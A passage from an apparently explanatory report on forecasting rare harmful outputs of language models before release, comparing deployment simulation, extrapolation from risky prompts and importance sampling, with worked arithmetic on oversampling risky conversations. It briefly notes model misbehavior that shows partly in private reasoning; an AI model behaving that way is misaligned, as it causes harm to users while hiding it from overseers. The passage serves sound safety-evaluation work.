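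Some estimators fail by returning exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied a related question, namely how often a randomly drawn input makes a particular word the model's first choice. Methods that search among inputs often found none that worked for the rarest words, and so estimated the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu instead split the rare event into a series of steps. A chance of one in a million can be the product of six steps, each with a chance of one in ten:

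(1/10)^6 = 1/1,000,000.

Each step is common enough to measure with a modest sample. On three very small models, this method did best on two and nearly tied for best on the third when overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad. When underestimates counted as much worse, an older method could win because it tended to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release a model would probably want the second kind of scoring, because an overestimate leads to extra checking, while an underestimate may lead to a release that does harm.

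### What each method assumes

The three main methods answer different questions and need different things:

| | Deployment simulation | Extrapolation from the riskiest prompts | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Failure rate in ordinary use | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt in a larger set | Elicitation probability of one prompt |
| Future use | People will use the new model much as they used the old one | Later prompts will come from the same mix as the test prompts | No assumption, but the result covers only the prompts tested |
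| Grader | Judges every simulated reply | Not needed if the bad answer is fixed in advance | Judges every sampled reply |
| Access | Real conversations and the new model | The model's word probabilities, or a great many replies | The model's internal weights |

A new model can change how people use it. If it is much better at medicine, more people will ask it about serious illnesses, and a simulation based on last month's conversations will contain too few of those questions. Williams and colleagues recommend using the most recent conversations available, but even those were with the old model.

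None of the methods avoids grader error without a drawback. When the true rate is low, false flags can outnumber real failures in a simulation, just as they do in production traffic. Importance sampling has the same limit, because it estimates how often the original model would write a reply that the grader flags. Extrapolation with a fixed answer needs no grader, but it misses all the other bad answers.

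Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so independent researchers can't apply Angell and colleagues' method to them. They can imitate deployment simulation with public conversations, as Williams and colleagues did using older conversations from WildChat. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. For kinds of misbehavior that show up partly in that reasoning, forecasts were off by an average factor of 3.1 without access to it and 2.5 with access.

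A company that has the conversations and the weights can combine the methods. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for having done so. Suppose a failure occurs in one reply out of ten million, always in the 1% of conversations that the company considers risky. Within that 1%, the rate is one in 100,000. If half of a million simulated replies come from the risky conversations, the expected count is

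500,000 × 1/100,000 = 5 failures,

compared with 0.1 in an ordinary sample of the same size. The company then multiplies the rate it finds by 1% to get back to one in ten million.

This works only if the company is right about where the failures are. The other half of the sample covers the remaining 99% of conversations, and even if it contains no failures, the rate there could be as high as 3 in 500,000. That is about 60 times the rate the company was trying to measure, and with 2.5 billion messages a day, it could mean nearly 15,000 failures a day.
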